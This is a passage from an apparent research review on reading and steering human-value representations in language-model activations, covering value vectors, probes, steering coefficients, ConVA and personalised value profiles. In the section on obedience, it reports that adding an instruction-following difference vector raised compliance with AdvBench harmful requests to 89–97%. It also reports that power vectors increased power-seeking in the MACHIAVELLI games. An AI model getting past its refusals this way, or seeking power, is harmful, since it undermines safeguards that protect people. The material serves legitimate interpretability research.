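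A foundation's vector can also vary with the texts used to compute it. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of vectors from five standard psychology scenarios per foundation. The cosine between the two vectors for the same foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21. Five scenarios are too few for a precise vector, so the true agreement may be higher. But projections onto two vectors with a cosine of 0.2 could order the same texts quite differently.

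### The right order on the wrong scale

Reblitz-Richardson's vectors all have length one, and the training sentences have no strength ratings, so the study mainly measures direction. But one of its tests is relevant to whether projections could measure how strongly a value applies.

Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes on plain statements and applied them to short stories about moral dilemmas. The directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in over 95% of pairs for every foundation. But the projections shifted to a different scale, so the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance at labelling each text separately with the cut-off learned from the plain statements.

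Suppose moral statements project at 5 and neutral ones at 1, so the probe learns a cut-off of 3. If moral stories project at 2.5 and neutral ones at 0.5, the moral stories still rank higher, but the probe labels every story neutral. A reading of 2.5 would suggest little moral content in a statement but a lot in a story.

A benevolence vector could have the same problem. It might correctly rank statements about holding a door, making a donation and rescuing someone, and correctly rank stories about the same acts, but give the rescue story a lower projection than the donation statement. To compare strength across kinds of text, researchers would first have to check the scale for each kind, using texts of known strength.

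## Reading and changing value strength in activations

The experiments closest to the question of value strength read or change a model's activations, but most measure something slightly different from strength.

### Turning a concept up while the text stays the same

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) asked 25 open-weight models to copy a neutral sentence exactly while thinking about a concept, such as bread, at an intensity of 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4. This kept the output almost fixed, so differences in length and wording couldn't explain changes in the projection.

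The vector for bread was the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" minus the average activation for 99 unrelated words. The experiment tested whether the projection of the copied sentence's activations onto this vector rose with the requested intensity.

The average rank correlation was above 0.9 in 11 of the 25 models. It rounded to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B but was 0.35 in GPT-OSS 120B. A model that could only separate the two lower levels from the two higher ones, and ordered each pair at random, would average 0.8, so the best models distinguished more than two levels. The figures may be slightly high, because Kowalski and colleagues measured each model at the layer where the order was clearest.

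Adverbs worked less reliably than numbers. Asking the model to think "intensely" about a concept raised the projection in GLM 4.7 Flash, lowered it in Mistral Small 3.1 24B, and made no clear difference in Gemma 3 27B. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that models may represent such adverbs in different ways.

Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.1 were also tested in VALUEFLOW's prompting experiment. The prompts set the target with words like "strongly", and both models changed their replies at least moderately. The two sets of results don't conflict, because the tasks are too different, but they are a reason not to assume that "strongly" raises an internal quantity just because the reply becomes stronger.

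The study also gives an example where the length of activations matters. When Gemma 3 27B was told not to think about a concept, its activations in later layers still pointed more towards the concept than they did without the instruction. But the activations also became shorter, which brought the projection back close to its usual level. The concept would still have seemed more active than usual if measured by cosine similarity alone.

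A similar experiment could use benevolence instead of bread, but it would measure how much attention the model gives to benevolence, not how strongly the value applies. Someone can think hard about holding a door and only briefly about donating a kidney. Testing for strength would require keeping the requested attention fixed while changing the act, then checking whether the projection was higher for donating a kidney than for holding a door.

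### Two vectors for each value

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, studied Schwartz's ten original values directly. They collected 26,334 value-related questions that people had asked chatbots and had models answer them both with an empty system prompt (the intrinsic condition) and with an instruction in the system prompt to prioritise a particular value (the prompted condition).

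GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value. The team averaged the activations over all tokens in each answer, then took the difference between the two groups' averages for each condition. This gives every value an intrinsic vector and a prompted vector. Most of the analysis uses Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Like the value vectors in the previous section, these vectors are computed from two groups of answers that don't distinguish degrees. But the labelling prompt gave GPT-4o-mini five levels to choose among, from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns". With those labels, researchers could compute the vector from one set of answers, project a new set onto it, and test directly whether answers that strongly align with a value project further than answers that somewhat align with it.

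One system prompt template describes how much a person values something on a scale from 1 to 6 and sets the score to 6. Another test would be to vary that score from 1 to 6 and measure the projection, which would be equivalent to the intensity levels for bread, but for values.

Averaging over tokens makes projections harder to interpret, because the average depends on how much of the answer expresses the value as well as how strongly it does so. Suppose each token in a plain answer projects at 1, and a remarkable offer of help adds 40 to the total. The offer raises the average from 1 to 3 in a 20-token answer, but only to 1.2 in a 200-token answer.

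The meaning of the lower group is also unclear. One published example of an answer that doesn't express achievement advises a user to stop tying self-worth to productivity, which seems to oppose achievement rather than be neutral towards it. If the group mixes neutral and opposing answers, its average doesn't mark the point where support turns into opposition.

### What the two vectors share

The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value partly overlap. Suppose they are (4, 2) and (4, −2). They share a component of 4 along the first axis and differ only along the second, where they point in opposite directions. Han and colleagues find these two axes with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors.

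They also remove one vector's overlap with the other. In the example, removing the intrinsic vector's overlap with the prompted vector leaves (1.6, 3.2), which is at right angles to the prompted vector. If this remainder still steers the model, the intrinsic vector must contain something useful that the prompted vector lacks.

The table shows how much each vector raised the value's score in Qwen2.5 7B when the team added four times the vector, averaged over the ten values and five languages. The questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 6. In the free-form version, the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10.

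| Vector added | Gain on questionnaire | Gain in free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted vector keeps much of its effect without the overlap. On the questionnaire, it keeps 73% of its effect, compared with 27% for the intrinsic vector. But in free-form answers both vectors keep about half, so the difference depends on the answer format.

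The two full vectors also raised questionnaire scores much more relative to the scale, by 35% and 44% of the range, compared with about 10% for free-form scores. The free-form answers may have started with higher scores and had less room to rise. Still, the vectors changed which option the model chose far more than they changed GPT-4o's ratings of how strongly the model's writing expressed the value.

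The shared axes partly reproduce Schwartz's circle. For Qwen2.5 7B, two dimensions capture 72.5% of the variation among the ten axes, compared with 22% for ten vectors at right angles to one another, so the axes lie close to a plane. Han and colleagues separately tested whether the axes form Schwartz's circle within that plane. The match was good for his four broad groups (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7) and better than chance for the ten individual values. The axes that capture the differences between the vectors didn't reproduce the circle.

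As in *Steering Geometry*, some of the similarity between values could come from answers that express several values at once. The shared axes also have length one, so the circle is again evidence only about direction.

The team also traced the vectors to individual neurons. Multiplying the activity of neurons aligned with the shared axis by seven raised Qwen2.5 7B's questionnaire scores by 1.44 on average. The same change raised them by 0.39 for neurons specific to the intrinsic vector and by 0.86 for neurons specific to the prompted vector. Multiplying existing activity comes closer than adding a fixed vector to turning up a value that the model is already representing. But in Qwen2.5 1.5B, doubling the activity of the shared neurons lowered the average score by 0.44. In Qwen2.5 7B, an automated analysis found a value-related meaning for only about 5–9% of the selected neurons.

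### Obedience inside a value vector

Han and colleagues subtracted each value's intrinsic vector from its prompted vector. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48, so prompting seems to add something that doesn't depend on the value.

They suspected that this was a tendency to follow instructions. To test this, they gave models harmful requests with system prompts that encouraged compliance, and added the average of the ten differences to the activations. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, this raised the success rate from 13% to 97% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 27% to 89% in Qwen2.5 7B. The same vector also helped models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but it helped little with tasks that seemed beyond the models' abilities, such as strict formatting.

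A high projection on the prompted benevolence vector could mean that the model is being very benevolent, or that it is following a system prompt closely. Anyone reading value strength from a prompted vector needs to account for both possibilities.

A comparison with persona vectors suggests the same problem. Han and colleagues compared their own vectors in Qwen2.5 7B with two of the persona vectors for character traits that Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in 2025. The benevolence vectors had cosines of 0.31 (intrinsic) and 0.42 (prompted) with the altruism vector. Power should be far from altruism, and the intrinsic power vector had a cosine of only 0.03 with it, but the prompted power vector had a cosine of 0.23. Persona vectors also come from prompts that assign a character, so part of that similarity may come from the prompting rather than from altruism.

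Adding the value vectors changed behaviour in the expected directions. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that track unethical choices, the power vectors increased power-seeking by 7–11% relative to the unsteered model, and the benevolence vectors reduced it by about 3%. This supports the claim that the vectors correspond to the intended values, but the games don't measure whether a larger projection means a stronger value.

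### Larger coefficients

To steer a model, Han and colleagues add a multiple of the value vector to the activation of every token at one layer:

new activation = old activation + αv

They tried coefficients (α) from 1 to 10 at each layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the vectors worked best in the middle layers, and the team reports that the effect grew linearly with α.

That growth has to stop because the questionnaire scale ends at 6. In one test, the average score was 2.92 without steering and 5.76 after adding the prompted vector with a coefficient of 5. At that rate, the score would reach 6 at a coefficient of about 5.4. Larger coefficients can still change the model, but the questionnaire can't measure a stronger value.

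Large coefficients also damage the model's other abilities. To limit this, the team chose the largest coefficient that lowered the model's score by less than five points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For Qwen2.5 7B, that coefficient was 4.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect didn't grow steadily. The table shows the gains from its prompted vectors at two coefficients.

| Outcome | Language | Gain with α = 2 | Gain with α = 4 |
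|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | English | 1.73 | 1.02 |
| Questionnaire | Chinese | 1.36 | −1.71 |
| Questionnaire | Korean | 0.43 | −1.10 |
| Free-form answers | English | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Free-form answers | Chinese | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Free-form answers | Korean | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Doubling the coefficient lowered the questionnaire gain in all three languages, while the gain in free-form answers rose or barely changed. The larger coefficient may therefore have disrupted the model's ability to choose among fixed options rather than weakened the values. A lower questionnaire score alone doesn't show that a value became weaker.

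Across a larger set of models, values that scored higher before steering also tended to gain less from it. The correlation was −0.66 for the intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for the prompted ones. Han and colleagues take this as confirmation of a ceiling effect.

The ceiling is real, but these correlations are weak evidence for it. The gain is the steered score minus the starting score, so the starting score is part of both quantities being correlated. If the steered scores were uncorrelated with the starting scores and had the same variance, the correlation would be −0.71 even without a ceiling.

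One of Han and colleagues' examples illustrates the ceiling better. A manager must decide whether to ask an employee with problems at home to work extra hours. Without steering, the model already suggests flexible hours and sharing the work among staff. With the benevolence vector, it says more firmly that the manager shouldn't ask, and also suggests counselling and time off. Han and colleagues describe the second answer as more structured and emphatic. A judge could prefer it for those qualities, even if both answers show about the same concern for the employee.

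### A larger coefficient is not a stronger value

When a score rises steadily with the coefficient, the dose-response curve shows that the vector has a causal effect whose size depends on how much of it researchers add. This isn't enough to conclude that the model normally uses length along that vector to represent strength.

To see why, suppose a model has no scale for benevolence. It either helps, with a reply that scores 6, or refuses, with a reply that scores 2. Adding one unit of the vector raises the log-odds of helping by 1. These numbers are invented.

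| Coefficient | Probability of helping | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 27% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 73% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 88% | 5.5 |

The average score rises smoothly even though the model never writes a moderately benevolent reply. A model's output probabilities usually change gradually when researchers push its activations gradually, so almost any vector that affects the choice would produce a curve like this. Researchers could distinguish this from a graded representation by looking at the scores of individual replies, which should move through 3, 4 and 5 as the push gets stronger if the representation is graded.

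The value vector is the difference between two group averages, so adding it once moves a typical answer's activations from one group's average to the other's. The search for the best coefficient started at 1, and the main experiments with Qwen2.5 7B used 4. Adding four times the vector could move the activations well beyond any that an ordinary benevolent answer produces. Individual answers vary around their group's average, so some may come close to that range, but the dose-response curve mostly describes changes larger than the typical natural difference.

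The same coefficient can also change the activations by different amounts for different vectors, because Han and colleagues don't rescale the vectors to length one before multiplying them by α. If the prompted vector is longer than the intrinsic one, it changes the activations more at a coefficient of 4, and part of its advantage may come from that extra length.

An experiment could test whether the natural difference in projection between mildly and strongly benevolent answers is large enough to produce the difference in strength. Suppose that, on texts people have scored for strength, strongly benevolent answers project 0.6 units further along the benevolence vector than mildly benevolent ones. Researchers could add the same 0.6 units while a model writes answers that would otherwise be mildly benevolent. If people then judged the new answers to be strongly benevolent, the natural difference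 would be large enough. If the answers changed only when researchers added 5 units, the vector could still be used to control the model, but the natural projection would poorly explain how strong its answers are.

### Just far enough to cross a threshold

A fixed coefficient pushes every activation by the same amount, even when the model is already expressing the value. ConVA, the method introduced in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), calculates a separate push for each activation.

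To find value vectors, the team first asked GPT-4o for sentences for and against security. The supporting sentences often mentioned finance or digital technology, while the opposing ones didn't, so a classifier trained on them could learn to detect the topic instead of the value. The team then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each supporting sentence into an opposing one, keeping the situation and sentence structure as similar as possible. Of the 25 most frequent content words on each side, the number that appeared on only one side fell from 22 to 8.

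ConVA uses 100 of these pairs for each value. Its vectors run from opposition to support, while those in *Steering Geometry* run from neutral texts to supporting ones. This makes ConVA's vectors better candidates for a signed scale, although its training texts aren't labeled by how strongly they support or oppose a value.

For each value, a yes/no probe gives every activation a score s, and the value vector v is the probe's weights w rescaled to length one. A separate model first decides whether the user's prompt has anything to do with the value. If it doesn't, ConVA changes nothing. If it does, ConVA checks whether the probe's probability for the value is below a chosen threshold P₀, and if so, adds the smallest multiple of v that reaches the threshold:

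ε = [log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − s] / ‖w‖

Suppose the threshold is 95%, which corresponds to a score of 2.94, and ‖w‖ is 2. An activation with a score of 0.4 needs a push of 1.27, one with a score of −3 needs a push of 2.97, and one with a score of 4 needs none because it is already above the threshold.

ConVA therefore decides how far to intervene by measuring how far the probe score is from certainty that the value is present. With the invented probe scores used earlier, ConVA would leave the activations for the kindly held door unchanged and push those for the secretly paid debts, although readers had rated paying the debts as far more benevolent. Raising the threshold would make ConVA push harder, but the target would still be a level of certainty that the value is present, not a specified strength.

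The method worked as intended. Three people marked whether each answer from Llama 2 7B prioritised the target value and whether it was fluent.

| Method | Prioritised the value | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to value it highly | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Fixed vector (CAA) | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

The fixed vector sometimes damaged the text. In one answer about traditional holidays, the model repeatedly wrote "holays". Jin and colleagues found that steering the last five layers was especially likely to harm fluency, perhaps because those layers mostly determine word choice. ConVA therefore does not steer them.

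The check on the prompt was just as important. On four MMLU subjects unrelated to the values, Llama 2 answered 47.6% of the questions correctly without steering, 45.5% with ConVA, and 27.2% with ConVA but without the check, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

ConVA also worked about as well when a prompt told the model to violate the target value. The formula helps explain this, because if the prompt moves the probe's score further below the threshold, ConVA changes the activation more. Cancelling out a prompt is useful for control, but it also makes the final activation a poor measure of how strongly the model would have expressed the value on its own.

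All these results measure whether an answer prioritised the value, not how strongly it did so. An answer counts as a success whether it mildly favours a family tradition or says the tradition must be kept whatever the consequences.

### Opposing values with similar vectors

In the middle of Llama 2 7B, ConVA's vectors for values in the same broad group tended to be similar, as Schwartz's theory predicts. But the vectors for security and self-direction, which belong to opposing groups, were also similar. Jin and colleagues conclude that models don't fully reproduce the human value system and may represent some conflicts between values differently than humans do.

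The training texts are another possible explanation. The prompts for all ten values asked GPT-4o to show the value's importance and suggested ending each text with a satisfying conclusion that reinforced it. Supporting texts for different values may therefore share a positive, encouraging tone. In Llama 3 8B, the top ten words that each vector made more likely included "inspiring" for both stimulation and universalism, and "Congratulations" for achievement.

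The opposing texts were meant to justify the character's behaviour, which should have reduced this difference in tone but may not have removed it. Centring the ten vectors, as Abootorabi and colleagues did with theirs, would remove any tone they share. If the security and self-direction vectors were still similar afterwards, the case for a real difference from Schwartz's theory would be stronger.

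The overlap matters for measuring strength even if it comes from tone. A text could project far along the security vector because it strongly supports security, strongly supports self-direction, or has an uplifting tone.

### From success to a requested strength

Kim and colleagues report that changing activations and injecting HiVES embeddings both gave only limited control over VALUEFLOW's values. This seems to conflict with ConVA's high success rates.

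The studies may disagree partly because they define success differently. ConVA counts an intervention as successful if the answer favours the value at all, while VALUEFLOW requires several distinct strengths on both sides of neutral. An intervention can change many verdicts from no to yes without moving the answers far along a scale. Han and colleagues' free-form results fit this explanation, since their vectors consistently raised the scores but only by about a tenth of the range. The studies also used different models, vectors and judges, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the definition of success.

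Setting strengths for several values at once is even harder. Jin and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, existing methods for combining concepts didn't reliably produce texts that matched the weights they requested for each value.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to match a model's advice to a person's priorities. They selected 152 people whose value profiles differed as much as possible from among 959 Americans who had answered a questionnaire. Each profile gives the importance of Schwartz's nineteen narrower values relative to that person's own average.

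For each request for advice, a language model labels every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method then calculates

target score = importance to the person × relevance to the request

and selects the two values with the highest scores. Suppose a user asks whether to take a secure job near her parents or travel for a year. The numbers are invented.

| Value | Importance | Relevance | Target score |
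|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Personal security | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hedonism | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Stimulation | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

The method chooses caring and personal security, although hedonism matters most to her in general. It uses degrees of importance and relevance, but only to decide which values to steer. If her importance score for caring rose from 1.2 to 2.4, it would choose the same two values.

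Unless the implementation excludes irrelevant values, the published rule can choose them as targets for people who care little about the relevant ones. For example, if stimulation were the only relevant value, its score of −0.4 would be lower than the irrelevant values' scores of zero, so the rule would choose two irrelevant values.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh then tell the model to follow the two chosen values. In one version, they also add the values' vectors to the model's activations. In another, they use small add-ons to the model's weights, trained on pairs of answers in which one expresses the value and the other doesn't. Naming the chosen values in the prompt matched people's priorities better than giving the model their full profiles. Adding the vectors improved the match further, and the trained add-ons improved it most.

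They limited the method to two values because adding more vectors weakened each one's effect and made the answers more likely to become unstable or incoherent. This is a practical problem for setting a whole profile by adding nineteen vectors with different coefficients. Self-enhancement values, which include power and achievement, were the hardest to steer, and Jin and colleagues also had lower success with power.

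The measures of success compare the order and relative weight of the values in a person's profile with those in the model's answer. They can show that an answer ranks caring above security, but not whether it expresses both values mildly or both strongly.
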